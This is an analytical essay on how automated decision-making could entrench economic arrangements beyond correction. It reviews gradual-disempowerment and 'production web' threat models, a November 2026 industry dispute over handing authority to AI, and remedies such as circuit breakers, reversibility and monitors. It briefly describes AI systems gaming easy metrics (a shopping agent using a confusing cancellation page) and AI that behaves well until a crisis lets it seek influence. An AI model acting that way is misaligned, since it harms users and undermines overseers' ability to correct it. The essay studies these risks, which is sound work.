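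The appeals court held that the unchangeable contracts are not property because nobody can own them. Ownership requires the power to keep others out, which nobody has over the pools. The court also observed that anyone with an internet connection, including the North Koreans, could still use the code despite the sanctions. It didn't decide whether the government could sanction Tornado Cash as an organisation, and it suggested that Congress might update the law. It also left open action against the parts of the system that people still control, such as the optional services that help users hide who pays the transaction fees.

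The people who ran Ethereum's computers reversed the DAO theft by acting together, which none of them could have done alone. They could in principle disable Tornado Cash's pools the same way, by adopting a changed version of Ethereum. But thousands of independent operators would find it far harder to agree on this. The DAO theft had identifiable victims, a known sum and an obvious remedy, while the pools serve lawful users as well as criminals, and much of the laundered money has already left them.

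"Irreversible" code is thus code that no one can change by giving an order. People can sometimes still change it if enough of them agree, or they can make it matter less. The pools hide payments well only while many people use them, so if lawful users left, the unchanged code would protect the remaining users less. Prosecutors can also pursue the people involved. Dutch authorities arrested one of the developers and the United States charged two others, though none of them could have switched off the pools even under a court order.

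A company can lose control of its software without deciding to, by dividing that control among several parties. For example, a supplier may be able to retrain a lender's credit model, while the lender sets the cut-off score and an outside firm provides the data, so none of them can correct a fault without the others. Shu and Wei argue that responsibility becomes harder to trace as machines make more of the decisions, because there are more possible paths from a person to an outcome. They assume this in their model, and good records can prevent it. But being able to trace a decision doesn't guarantee that anyone can change it. A public ledger records every payment into and out of Tornado Cash's pools, and investigators can see which contract made it, but that contract has no operator they could order to stop.

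## The argument from delegation to lasting loss of control

Nobody can order a change to Tornado Cash's pools, because the developers deliberately gave up that power. Several researchers fear that large parts of an economy could end up in a similar position without anyone deciding it, as firms and governments let machines do more of the work. Their argument has four premises:

1. Competition rewards those who remove slow human checks.
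2. Without those checks, faults take effect faster than people correct them.
3. Arrangements that nobody corrects become entrenched.
4. As the economy needs people less, people lose the means to force a change.

If all of these hold, some economic arrangements could become permanent against the wishes of most people who live under them. Each work discussed below includes part of this list, but none sets it out exactly as given here.

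Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, warn that evidence for one step of such an argument doesn't automatically support the rest. People who delegate decisions may keep the right to take them back, other systems to turn to, and institutions that can revise the arrangement. Delegation leads to permanent disempowerment only if all of these stop offering a realistic way back. A chain of likely steps can also be unlikely as a whole. If each premise had a 70% chance of being true given the ones before it, all four would hold with a probability of 24%. At 90% each, the figure is 66%. (The percentages only illustrate the arithmetic.)

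### Losing control without a takeover

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, gave an early version of the argument in *What failure looks like* (2019). He distinguished easily measured goals, such as reducing reported crime, from the goals people really have, such as preventing crime. Machine learning works by trying many strategies and keeping those that score well, so it helps most with goals that can be measured. The operator of a shopping agent, for example, can easily measure how many households keep subscribing, but not how well the agent serves those households. A program that tries thousands of ways to keep subscribers may end up using a confusing cancellation page because it retains more of them than cheaper groceries do.

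People can notice this and choose a better measure. Christiano expected such repairs to work for a while, until the economy became too complex for people to repair by their own reasoning. They would then hand the repairs to machines, which would again learn by trial and error from something easy to measure. He thought people might never all agree that things had gone wrong, partly because they really would be getting richer for some time. The four premises don't depend on the more sudden danger described in the second half of his post, in which some AI systems seek influence and behave well only until a crisis gives them a reason to stop.

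Andrew Critch's *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021) is less concerned with any one system's goals than with robust agent-agnostic processes, which tend towards the same result whoever carries out each step. His example is a group walking to a restaurant. If someone stops to look in a shop window, the others keep walking and the straggler catches up, and it hardly matters who is in front.

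In Critch's main story, about a "production web", companies buy software that manages staff and makes business decisions, and companies without it fall behind. The most automated companies find it quickest to deal with one another. In time, firms in mining, construction, property and manufacturing supply each other with everything they need, and nobody outside can follow or stop what they do. In one version managers lose their jobs first and in another engineers do, but both end the same way. Critch concluded that fixing or closing a single company would not be enough, and that people should also look for ways to reduce the competitive pressure. His stories end with human extinction, which is a much stronger claim than that an economic arrangement would last.

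*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) gives the fullest version of the argument, in six claims. First, economies, states and cultures serve people fairly well at present, though nothing guarantees it. Second, they do so because people deliberately influence them, for example by voting and choosing what to buy, and because all three need human labour and thought. Third, if they come to need people less, both influences weaken. Fourth, AI will more effectively pursue whatever these systems already reward, including things that harm people. Fifth, because the three systems affect one another, a failure in one can spread, as when a rich industry pays for favourable laws. Sixth, if all three drift far enough from serving people, people will be unable to command resources or influence outcomes, perhaps not even enough to survive.

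The economic part of the argument rests on people providing much of both the demand and the supply. Consumer spending makes up around 70% of American GDP, and about 60% of GDP has gone to labour for over a century. Kulveit and colleagues think that if AI replaces human labour, most of that money will stop going to workers, who will then have less influence as consumers too.

The argument involves two kinds of disempowerment. In *relative disempowerment*, people may be richer than ever, through shares or a basic income, but lose their influence over what the economy produces. In *absolute disempowerment*, people struggle to afford land, energy or food because AI-run businesses outbid them. The conclusion about lasting arrangements still holds if there is only relative disempowerment, which growing prosperity could make hard to see.

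### Whether competition removes human checks

Kulveit and colleagues name four incentives to replace people with AI. Firms that let AI decide about investments and supplies may decide better and faster than rivals that insist on close oversight. AI is also easier to multiply, because training a new expert takes years while running another copy of a program takes only computing power. Employers must pay social contributions for people and follow rules on their wages and safety, but few equivalent requirements apply to AI. Firms and workers also invest less in skills they expect machines to take over, which makes replacement more likely. These incentives are reasons to expect a trend, but the paper doesn't measure how strong any of them is.

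Competition could remove human checks even if no firm changed its policy. Suppose half of an industry's output comes from firms where people approve every important decision, and these firms grow by 5% a year. The other half comes from firms that have dropped this step and grow by 10% a year. After 20 years the second group produces 72% of the output, and after 50 years it produces 91%.

Now suppose faults destroy some of the unchecked firms each year, as a faulty router nearly destroyed Knight Capital. If they destroy more than about 4.5% of these firms a year, the firms with human approval grow faster on average and win the market instead. Competition therefore rewards removing checks only if the firm saves more than it loses to the additional faults. This is most likely where customers or outsiders bear most of the harm.

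The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor similarly argue in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that poorly controlled AI will often make too many errors to be worth using. They also expect AI to spread through the economy over decades, because organisations have to change how they work before they benefit much from a new technology. Factories, for example, took decades to benefit fully from electric motors because they first had to rearrange production around them.

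Slow adoption gives people more time to correct mistakes, but it doesn't show that the process will stop. Critch's story requires only that banks and governments fall behind eventually. Some adoption has also been very fast. Anthropic's model Claude wrote over 90% of the company's code in September 2026, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* (2026). But an AI company is unusually willing to use its own product, and programmers can test code much sooner than a bank can learn whether a loan will be repaid.

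The AI industry provides some of the best evidence of competitive pressure. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) describes executives and researchers who increasingly think they can't safely slow down alone and are asking governments, rivals and outside institutions to restrain everyone. In an essay quoted in Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called AI "such a glittering prize" that civilisation would find it very hard to restrain. Saying that competition leaves it no choice is convenient for a company, but one that wants everyone to slow down and won't do so alone is behaving as the premise predicts. Most retailers and wholesalers, by contrast, were still letting their agents look things up but not act.

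The number of people still at work may be a poor measure of this process. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people use chatbots, suggests that workers will compete with teams of people and AI before they compete with AI alone. If such teams win business but their work reflects human values less well, important parts of the economy could drift away from those values even while people still hold every job. The change may also come with little warning. In an economic model in *Organizing Intelligence* (2026), firms sometimes reduce their share of human workers gradually. But if an industry already consists of all-human and all-machine firms, a small improvement in AI can eliminate the all-human firms at once.

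### Whether correction has to fall behind

Knight Capital and Australia's Robodebt scheme show that correction can come too late. They are weaker evidence that it comes too late *because* nobody checks each decision, since much of the delay in correcting Robodebt came from officials who had little wish to act.

Narayanan and Kapoor also dispute the assumption that people control a system only if they approve what it does. They list other methods, many long used in engineering and computer security, such as audits, monitoring, strict limits on what a program can access, and devices that stop it when something goes wrong. They expect a growing share of human work to consist of controlling AI in these ways. The five-second pause in the 2010 flash crash is a good example because it worked at machine speed and nobody had to approve a trade. But somebody had to foresee the kind of problem it would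 address. It is easy to set a price limit in advance, but hard to write a rule that detects when a lending model has begun to treat a district unfairly.

Another objection is that institutions can also use AI to speed up. A regulator could have software read every complaint on the day it arrives, and a tribunal that finds an error in one file could check a hundred thousand others for it. This would help a great deal with detecting and understanding faults, but less with deciding what to do about them. Suppose an authority takes 24 months to correct a fault, 12 to find and understand it and 12 to get everyone involved to agree on a remedy. If AI makes finding and understanding the fault a hundred times faster, the correction still takes just over 12 months. Much of the delay to the American audit trail also came from the need to reach agreement.

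Kulveit and colleagues also suggest ways to shorten the second half, including faster democratic procedures and AI delegates that negotiate on people's behalf. An AI delegate could work through the details of a rule in seconds, but the people it represents would still need time to check whether it had agreed to something they didn't want, so some of the delay would remain.

Critch wrote one version of his story with adaptable institutions in mind. Banks automate to keep up with the production web, and regulators demand more frequent and detailed reports. Some countries then loosen their rules to attract automated companies, and their economies boom. Stricter countries either follow them or lose importance. Faster regulators don't solve this problem, because countries are competing through their rules. An agreement among countries might solve it, but the story doesn't include one.

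Christiano's answer is about how well machines can correct faults. A machine that looks for faults also learns from some measure of success. If a welfare agency rewards its fault-finding software for reducing complaints, the software may make the complaint form harder to find. This is a good reason to keep people involved in choosing and testing the measure, but it doesn't show that automated correction must fail, since two systems built separately, with different measures, can expose each other's mistakes.

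### Whether neglected arrangements entrench

An arrangement can go uncorrected for years and still be easy to end, as Robodebt was. The third premise therefore holds only if additional causes are present, such as systems that depend on the arrangement or the loss of staff. These causes are fairly common, but organisations can measure and often prevent them.

This premise is also in tension with the one about competition. If competition is fierce enough to drive out a firm that pauses for human approval, it should also drive out a firm that can't replace an outdated credit model. The same pressure that removes human checks would then break up many arrangements before they became locked in.

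The two premises can hold together when the harm falls on people outside the firm, because competition gives the firm no reason to fix it. They can also do so when the whole market shares the arrangement, as with a railway gauge or the shopping agent's technical standard, because a firm that abandons it alone loses business. These conditions are narrower than the premise alone suggests, but they cover some important cases.

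Political decisions, as well as markets, can provide a way out of such a trap. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, observes that one such decision, the Gauge Act of 1846, settled Britain's dispute over railway gauges. A government can do most about arrangements that firms can't leave one by one, as long as people can make it act.

### What people could still do to force a change

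People can put pressure on a government or a company by voting, suing, striking, boycotting or refusing to carry out orders. Kulveit and colleagues think most of these work because governments and companies need people. States need police officers and soldiers who obey, officials who apply the law, and workers who pay taxes. Each of these people can object, but AI could eventually replace all of them.

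Suppose a government gets $80 of every $100 of its revenue from taxes on workers' wages and spending. A strike that stops half of these taxes costs it $40. If AI companies later provide $90 of every $100 and workers provide only $10, the same strike costs it $5. The workers have lost most of their bargaining power, although they still have the right to strike.

The closest historical comparison is with *rentier states*, which live mainly from oil or other natural resources. Because such a state doesn't depend on its citizens' taxes, it has less reason to give them a say, and it can use its resource income to keep the army and wealthy families loyal. *Position* (2026), a paper in favour of taxing AI use, goes further and claims that most people in Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty. That is wrong about Saudi Arabia and Oman, which are fairly rich and provide extensive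 public services. They are better evidence for relative disempowerment, because their citizens live quite well but have little power over their rulers.

Norway shows that the outcome is not automatic. It was already a democracy with strong institutions when it found oil, and it has remained one. Retired people also fit the theory poorly, because most of them do no paid work, yet governments take great care not to offend them because they vote. Defenders of the argument can answer that pensioners live in societies that depend heavily on workers, many of whom are pensioners' children or expect to retire themselves. No country has yet run without needing most of its people, so neither position has been properly tested.

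Owning shares in AI companies may not be a safer source of influence than work. Kulveit and colleagues cite a comparison with England's landed aristocracy, which began the industrial revolution with most of the wealth but still lost power to entrepreneurs. Redistribution by the state could make up for lost wages but weaken citizens' political position, because a government that no longer needs their taxes gains economic power over them if they live on its payments. Wages would not necessarily provide a warning. In one simplified projection in *Gradual Disempowerment*, they rise at first and then collapse before machines can do every task.

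Jedlička's main criticism is that such scenarios leave out resistance. He argues that Kulveit and colleagues consider feedback that makes the problem worse but neglect feedback that would slow it, and that they treat people almost as onlookers. English textile workers broke machines in 1811 and 1812, and farm labourers destroyed threshing machines in the early 1830s. Hollywood writers went on strike in 2023, partly over rules for AI. Jedlička adds that many of the workers now at risk are highly skilled professionals, who may be better placed to organise. He also expects the European Union, China and the United States to follow different paths, which makes a global and permanent loss of influence less likely.

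Jedlička's criticism seriously weakens the idea of a smooth, unopposed decline, but it is less clear that resistance would succeed. He acknowledges that the direct effects of the machine-breaking were often short-lived, and he expects people whose jobs depend on AI to form a powerful group in its defence. Kulveit and colleagues add that AI could help a government predict and suppress protests. Christiano expected some states to slow down and quickly fall behind in wealth and military power.

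The Hollywood writers could put pressure on the studios because the studios needed scripts. People who expect to lose such power have good reason to use it early, while a strike still costs employers money. The long public argument about AI makes early action more likely, which is one of the better reasons to doubt the fourth premise. That premise is the least certain of the four because it concerns an economy that doesn't exist yet, and the comparisons with oil states and aristocrats fit it only loosely.

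### Goals that could last a million years

Even if people could no longer force a change, an arrangement might still end on its own. Rulers die, people forget what an organisation was for, and new inventions overturn old industries. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman argue in Forethought's *AGI and Lock-in* that AI could remove most of these sources of change. They assume artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as any particular person.

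Storing a goal accurately is the easiest part. Suppose a computer keeps several copies of one binary digit, and each copy independently has a 1% chance of an error in a year. At the end of each year, the computer resets all the copies to the majority value.

| Copies | Chance that the majority is wrong |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 100 |
| 3 | about 1 in 3,400 |
| 5 | about 1 in 100,000 |

More copies make errors rarer, and storing them in many places protects the data from local disasters such as earthquakes. An institution could preserve entire AI minds this way and ask them what its founders would have wanted in situations no written rule covers.

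Keeping AI systems faithful to a goal is harder while they learn new things. Finnveden and his co-authors suggest often resetting a system to an earlier, well-tested state. For an important decision, the institution could start several fresh copies, give each different information, let them discuss the question and follow the majority. Other systems could monitor those that need long experience for their work. If some line of thought kept changing the systems' values, a very cautious institution could forbid it, even if that ended progress in philosophy.

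The three authors say they are writing about what is feasible and say little about how likely it is. They consider the arguments about storage and protection from outside threats solid. They are less sure that anyone can give AI the intended goals and prevent all drift, although they know of no credible objection to this. The institution they describe would also need enormous power. In their scenario, most of the world's economic and military powers agree to set it up and let it defend itself, after which it could last for millions of years. A company trying to preserve its fees would have no such protection from courts, armies or competitors.

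They do give some reasons why people might want such stability. A group may wish to protect its ideals, or simply to survive a period in which AI makes political change much faster. The founders could also make an institution stable for a few decades at first and extend this later. Even small risks add up over a long time. If a society had a 0.1% chance each year of entering a state that it could never leave, it would have a 63% chance of doing so within a thousand years. This calculation assumes that the yearly risk stays the same, but people who understood the danger might reduce it.

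Lasting institutions could also be good. Finnveden and his co-authors say people might want to keep basic human rights and a ban on the most destructive weapons for a very long time, and note that some stability may be needed to stop bad values from becoming permanent. This counts against treating all permanence as harmful, but it does not dispute any of the four premises.

This long-run step also fits the rest of the argument less well than it seems to. Finnveden and his co-authors describe an institution that someone designs to protect chosen goals, while Critch and Kulveit describe a drift that nobody designs. In a drifting economy, prices, companies and products might keep changing, and the only lasting feature would be that people had no say in them. The argument therefore supports a lasting loss of influence more than the permanence of any particular price, fee or benefit rule, which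 would last a million years only if somebody powerful wanted it to.

### The dispute of November 2026

AI companies began arguing publicly about gradual loss of control in late November 2026. Mills (2026) reported in the Axios article *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency* on 25 November that some Anthropic employees think humanity will hand authority to superintelligent systems, which are far more capable than any person, and in many cases should. The reasoning is that if AI can prevent disasters or cure diseases much better than people can, refusing to let it decide becomes irrational or even unethical.

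Mills also collected past remarks by Amodei. In February, he had told the *New York Times* that "we really want to turn it over" to AI in cases where lives and safety are at stake. In a 2024 essay, he described one possible economy in which AI systems distribute resources according to what they think makes sense to reward in people, perhaps using principles derived from human values. He had also said that in many cases people would want to stay in charge even if they made worse decisions.

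Leaders of other companies were already objecting to the idea without naming Anthropic. Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, wrote that people should not accept a "handover" of society to AI. Sam Altman, who heads OpenAI, said that people should have agency over the future. Dean Ball, who leads OpenAI's work on long-term policy, told Mills that expecting a handover was extremely common among people who work on AI safety, though not all of them welcomed it. In August, Ball had written in *Introducing Intelligence Age* (2026) that his team's main question was how to restructure a free society so that it preserves individual rights and agency.

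Amodei replied the same day. *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (Castro, 2026), published in *Newsweek*, reports that he called it "absurd" to suggest he wanted to surrender human free will, and wrote that AI should remain subject to legitimate democratic processes. In his view, greater efficiency would no more justify giving up self-determination to AI than to an autocrat. An Anthropic spokesperson had already told Axios that the company trains Claude not to undermine human oversight. Axios stood by its story, and The Straits Times noted that Amodei's post did not address his earlier remarks.

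The reply relied on a distinction between AI that governs society and AI that completes a task from beginning to end, such as driving a car, designing a cancer drug or writing software. Amodei favoured much more of the second, but thought companies might need to slow down or stop if automation threatened severe job losses, or if AI was building the next generation of AI without enough human supervision. He also accused unnamed rivals of using phrases like "human control" for commercial and political advantage while building much the same products. Constantin (2026), in *Amodei says he does not want to ‘surrender human free will’*, reports that Mustafa Suleyman of Microsoft agreed. Castro thought the executives might differ less in practice than their language suggested, which seems right, since Altman had called a gradual handover a "terrible idea" and Amodei rejected one too.

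The journalist Garrison Lovely found this agreement unconvincing. In *Dario Amodei Has a Funny Conception of Democracy*, Lovely (2026) argued that a truly democratic approach is incompatible with replacing people with machines, because nobody voted for that project or would if asked. Lovely is guessing about how people would vote, but the point that nobody has voted identifies a real gap in Amodei's position, since a company can automate millions of jobs without asking anyone's permission to govern.

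Amodei's distinction is clear for a single car journey or a single loan. It is less clear for a bank that lets one model decide every application, because those decisions together determine who in a town can buy a house. No one has handed government to a machine, but the model's decisions have much the same effect as a housing policy. The distinction still holds as long as voters, through a legislature or a regulator, can change the lending rules and make the bank follow them. The four premises describe how voters might keep the legal right to do this but lose the practical ability.

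## Ways to keep fast automated decisions correctable

Voters' and regulators' practical ability to change an automated arrangement depends partly on what they set up before anything goes wrong. Correction fails when detecting a fault, understanding it, deciding what to do and acting together take longer than L, the time in which the effects become lasting. A remedy can slow the decisions, make them easier to undo, keep another way of doing the work available, or speed up the correction. Each of these has drawbacks, and a rule that stops a runaway trading program may not help a town that can't stop using its shopping agent.

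### Halting the market at 7, 13 and 20%

A *circuit breaker* is a rule that automatically halts or slows activity when a price or other measure crosses a set limit. American exchanges adopted market-wide breakers in 1988, a year after share prices fell 22.6% in one day. The *Report of the Market-Wide Circuit Breaker (“MWCB”) Working Group* (2021) explains the current version, which dates from 2012. Each morning, software calculates the values of the S&P 500 index that would be 7%, 13% and 20% below the previous day's close. Once trading opens at 9:30, the software compares the index with these values every second.

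| Fall in the index | Before 3:25 p.m. | From 3:25 p.m. |
|---|---|---|
| 7% | 15-minute halt | No halt |
| 13% | 15-minute halt | No halt |
| 20% | Market closes for the day | Market closes for the day |

The 7% and 13% halts can each happen only once a day. After a halt, each share reopens with an auction that sets a single price for the waiting orders.

Separate price limits protect individual stocks. For most large companies, trades must stay within 5% of the stock's average price over the previous five minutes. If the price stays stuck at the limit for 15 seconds, trading in that stock pauses for five minutes. This rule would have prevented the sale of Accenture shares for a cent in 2010.

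The 2012 version of the market-wide breaker first halted trading in March 2020, as the coronavirus spread.

| Date | Start of halt | Lowest point of the day | Close |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 March | 9:34:13 a.m. | −8.0% | −7.6% |
| 12 March | 9:35:44 a.m. | −9.6% | −9.5% |
| 16 March | 9:30:01 a.m. | −12.2% | −12.0% |
| 18 March | 12:56:17 p.m. | −9.8% | −5.2% |

The halts promptly stopped trading in more than 9,000 shares and funds. Prices fell further on all four days, but they soon became less volatile from second to second. The working group, made up of exchanges and the brokers' regulator with advisers from large trading and investment firms, concluded that the halts had calmed the market and done no harm. However, it couldn't observe the same days without halts. The World Federation of Exchanges, another industry body, also found that selling pressure eased after trading resumed. A halt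 gives people time to read the news and find buyers, but it can't keep prices up when there is a good reason for them to fall.

### China's four days with a circuit breaker

China introduced a market-wide circuit breaker at the start of 2016. A 5% move in an index of 300 large companies halted trading for 15 minutes, and a 7% move closed the market for the day. Falling prices reached both limits on 4 January, the first day of trading, and again on 7 January. Shanghai Daily's *Regulator dumps circuit breaker* reports that on 7 January the index was down 5% by 9:42 and down 7% two minutes after trading resumed. The market was open for only about a quarter of an hour in total that day, and the regulator suspended the breaker that night.

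The regulator blamed a *magnet effect*, in which investors hurry to sell before a halt can stop them, pushing the price towards the limit. A fund that needs to raise cash today would normally sell gradually over the afternoon. But if the index is already down 6% and a 7% fall would close the market until tomorrow, selling everything now is safer, and other funds have the same incentive.

A fund has more reason to rush to trade before a halt if the halt will be long and the limit is close. China's two limits were two percentage points apart, and reaching the second closed the market for the day. The American limits are six and seven points apart, and the first two halts last 15 minutes each. Analysts quoted in Fortune's *China suspends market circuit breaker after stock rout* (2016) thought the Chinese limits were too low and too close together.

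American exchanges had already made a similar mistake. In October 1997 their circuit breaker halted trading when the market had fallen about 4.5%, then closed the market when the fall reached about 7%. Falls of 4.5% had happened on 11 earlier days since 1945. In April 1998 the exchanges raised the limits to 10%, 20% and 30%, which were too high to halt trading during the crash of May 2010, when the market fell about 9%.

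Economists disagree about how strong the magnet effect is. *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers* (Chen, Petukhov and colleagues, 2024) compares a model market with and without a breaker, as MIT Sloan explains. In the model, prices swung much more as they approached the limit, which made a halt more likely, and market data supported this prediction. The model also showed that a breaker could leave investors better or worse off overall.

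The American working group concluded that there was no magnet effect in March 2020 because the index kept falling after each halt and settled at levels unrelated to the limits. This is weak evidence, since the magnet effect concerns what happens before a halt. Three of the four halts also came within six minutes of the opening, which left little time for a rush to trade beforehand. The World Federation of Exchanges has better evidence against the effect. It found that traders held back from aggressive trading just before the halts. The effect may be small when investors know they can trade again in 15 minutes.

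China's breaker was only one cause of the fall. The yuan had just dropped sharply, and a ban on sales by large shareholders was about to expire. A commentary in Shanghai Daily, *Circuit breaker suspended. Now what?*, concluded that the breaker magnified the fall but did not start it. Kim, Suardi and Zhao, in *Unintended consequences of market wide circuit breakers in China*, found that the halts delayed price discovery and made the market more volatile.

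### Auctions every tenth of a second

*The High-Frequency Trading Arms Race* (Budish, Cramton and Shim, 2015) proposed slowing down ordinary trading as well. Most exchanges handle orders one at a time, so traders profit from being slightly faster than everyone else. Suppose a trader is offering a share for $100 when news arrives that makes it worth $101. The trader tries to cancel the offer while others try to accept it, and whoever is quickest gets the extra dollar. In a *frequent batch auction*, the exchange would collect orders for, say, a tenth of a second and then match them all at a single price. The trader would usually have time to cancel. If not, the buyers would have to outbid one another, which would push the price towards $101.

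With an auction every tenth of a second, being a ten-thousandth of a second faster would matter only if news arrived in the last ten-thousandth of a second before an auction, a chance of 1 in 1,000. Firms would have much less reason to spend money on speed. Budish and colleagues also told an American regulator that auctions should make mini flash crashes less likely, because more orders would be waiting at each moment. But nobody can review a trade in a tenth of a second, so the auctions would reduce the reward for speed without restoring human review.

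Taiwan's stock exchange used batch auctions, about five seconds apart, until it switched to continuous trading on 23 March 2020. Trading costs rose sharply that day, as the theory predicts, but the pandemic was disrupting markets at the same time, so the increase is hard to interpret. The trading firm Citadel Securities studied the switch and found that continuous trading was cheaper and kept prices steadier, according to The TRADE. The firm earns its money in continuous markets, so its finding needs independent support.

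### Stopping a faulty AI model everywhere

In June 2026, Breeden raised the idea of market-wide stops that would limit or halt trading if faulty AI models caused a meltdown. An ordinary circuit breaker only has to track a price, but to stop one model, an authority would need to know which firms use it and for what, and have good reason to think it is causing the trouble.

Danielsson and Uthemann (2024), in *Artificial intelligence and financial crises*, suggest a register in which financial firms record the AI systems they use for critical functions. Britain already has a scheme for supervising outside suppliers whose failure could threaten the financial system, but the government had not applied it to any company by April, according to Breeden (2026), in *Response to TSC inquiry report on AI in financial services*.

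Stopping an automated system can also do damage. In February, members of a group that advises British regulators asked whether a kill switch might block payments across the financial system, according to the Bank of England's *Artificial Intelligence Consortium minutes* (2026). Danielsson's *AI and financial stability* (2025) similarly warns that firms can't simply turn off AI they depend on. If a bank turns off its cash-management AI at noon, other banks may not get money they were counting on that afternoon.

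Stopping the bank's AI in stages would be safer. It could lose permission to take on new risks but keep making routine payments below a set size, while simpler software or staff take over the rest. The bank has to build and test this arrangement in advance, which makes it more expensive than an off switch. Danielsson and Uthemann also doubt that the halting rules that restrained older trading programs will work as well on AI that can adapt to them, though no one has yet tested this in a real market.

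### Trades and payments that people can undo

In March 2020, the options exchanges cancelled about 5,000 trades made after the trading halts began. On the futures exchange, staff learned of each halt from a conference call and stopped trading manually about a minute late. About 4,400 contracts changed hands in the meantime, and the exchange let all those trades stand.

Cancelling a trade can hurt someone who did nothing wrong. Suppose a trader buys an option and sells shares to offset the risk. If the exchange cancels only the option trade, the trader is left with a risky bet on the shares. Exchanges can make cancellations fairer by publishing narrow rules about which trades they will cancel, so that traders can plan for them.

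Delay is another way to make L longer. American share trades now settle one business day after the parties agree on them, compared with two until May 2024. A longer gap leaves more time to find mistakes, but more time for one side to go bankrupt before paying. Regulators shortened the gap largely to reduce that risk.

A bank can delay fewer payments by holding only the riskiest ones. The bank in the earlier example sent ten wrong payments a second for 45 minutes and lost 21,000 of them, because it could recall a payment only within ten minutes of sending it. Suppose it holds payments to new recipients for an hour, and these make up 5% of all payments but 80% of the wrong ones. It would lose only 4,200, and 95% of payments would still go through at once.

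AI agents complicate payment disputes. Breeden lists several unsettled questions, including how people can safely authorise an agent to make many purchases and who is liable when one is wrong. If a shopping agent mistakenly orders forty cartons of eggs, the household, the shop, the bank or the agent's operator could have to pay. Only the operator can correct the agent's software, so making the operator pay for such mistakes would give it a reason to do so.

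### What it is worth to keep a choice open

Suppose a firm is thinking of handing a task to an AI system for good. There is a 70% chance that this will gain 10 (say, in millions of euros) and a 30% chance that it will lose 15. The expected result is

0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 15 = 2.5.

If the firm could take the task back soon enough to cut the loss to 3, the expected result would be

0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 3 = 6.1.

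Being able to reverse the decision is therefore worth up to 3.6. This is a simple example of the value Arrow and Fisher saw in being able to change course later. If staff notice the fault late and can only cut the loss to 9, reversibility is worth 1.8, so part of its value depends on detecting faults quickly.

Li also describes a related comparison by the economists Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck, who likened making an irreversible commitment to using up a financial option. A positive expected gain is not enough to justify the commitment, because it must also be worth more than the flexibility it destroys. In the example, permanent delegation has an expected gain of 2.5. A reversible version that costs 2 more to set up still has an expected gain of 4.1 after that cost, so the firm should choose it.

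Reversibility can also justify automation that would otherwise be too risky. If the chance of success is only 55%, permanent delegation has an expected loss of 1.25, while the reversible version has an expected gain of 4.15 before subtracting its extra cost.

A firm will spend too little on reversibility if other people bear most of the losses. Suppose the firm in the first example bears only a third of any loss. Being able to reverse the decision then saves it 4 instead of 12 if things go wrong, which is worth 1.2 on average. It won't pay 2 for a reversible system, even though the system would save everyone a combined 3.6 on average. A regulator can require the system, or make the firm liable for the whole loss so that buying the system is in the firm's interest. Liability works only if victims can trace the harm to the firm and the firm has enough money to pay.

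### Rules that expire

An expiry date shifts the burden of persuasion from a rule's opponents to its supporters, because the rule ends unless they win the argument for keeping it.

The American circuit breakers show how temporary approval can work. The SEC approved the January 1997 limits for only one year. When they proved too low that October, the exchanges already had to decide what would replace them, and they had new limits by April 1998. The 2012 rules also began as a trial, but they were still temporary in 2021, when the working group recommended making them permanent. Renewal can easily become a formality if nobody has to produce evidence for it.

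A two-year limit would have brought Robodebt up for renewal in July 2017. No court ruled the scheme unlawful until late 2019, though the judge who approved the latest compensation thought its unlawfulness was already clear by 2017. Ministers might still have renewed it, since they thought it was saving money. But if renewal had required a vote in parliament and a sample of debts checked by hand, they would have had to defend income averaging in public more than two years before the scheme ended.

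Expiry dates also discourage useful investment. If a shop pays €30,000 for software and expects to use it for ten years, the software costs €3,000 a year. If the shop's permission to use it might lapse after three years, the shop has to allow for a cost of €10,000 a year. An expiry date therefore makes most sense for a new system whose effects are uncertain, and the term can be longer once there is evidence that the system works.

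### Back-ups that don't share the fault

An expiry date is of little use if nobody can do the work another way. Regular drills are a fairly cheap way to find out whether anyone can. American exchanges and the companies that distribute their prices rehearse market-wide halts several times a year. While preparing a rehearsal in 2019, they discovered that the main exchanges had different plans for reopening the day after a 20% fall. They also found that, on the day of the fall, the price distribution system would have rejected some exchanges' official closing prices, which mutual funds rely on. They fixed both problems in March 2020, the month of the four halts.

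Drills can maintain skill too. Suppose the welfare agency that needs 120 people to do its work by hand gives 120 employees other jobs but has each decide cases by hand one day in twenty. This takes the working time of six full-time employees, much less than keeping 120 people in reserve. The agency may also find faults by comparing their decisions with the software's.

A back-up computer helps much less if it can fail for the same reason as the main one. Suppose each fails on 1% of days. If the failures are independent, both fail on one day in 10,000. If half of each computer's failures come from a shared cause, such as a faulty update to the same software, both fail on at least one day in 200. Breeden mentions the faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike that disrupted organisations in 2024, and asks whether important financial firms should have completely separate back-up systems.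 She also raises the possibility of requiring them to be able to rebuild their core systems quickly from "bare metal", meaning machines with no software on them.

Customers can also fall back on another institution. In December 2022, when Russian attacks were causing blackouts, Ukraine's central bank and commercial banks launched Power Banking, a network of branches with back-up electricity and communications that can keep offering basic services. Breeden suggests considering whether one financial firm should be able to take over another's basic functions after a cyberattack. Such a takeover would require compatible records and spare capacity that seldom earns anything, so firms are unlikely to provide enough of it without a rule or public money.

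### Monitors that work at machine speed

Some faults need a response within seconds, which only a machine can provide. Suppose a monitoring program checks the agent that takes 36,000 actions an hour, of which one in a thousand is faulty. The monitor blocks 95% of the faulty actions and 1% of the good ones, so each hour it blocks 34 of the 36 faults along with 360 good actions. Three or four people could review everything it blocks, compared with the 300 needed to review every action. But over 90% of the actions they review would be harmless, which would make it harder for them to stay alert.

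A monitor can limit the damage from a fault without identifying its cause. Knight Capital lost about $10 million a minute while its engineers looked for the cause. If a program had stopped the router after two minutes for buying far too many shares, the loss would have been around $20 million instead of more than $460 million.

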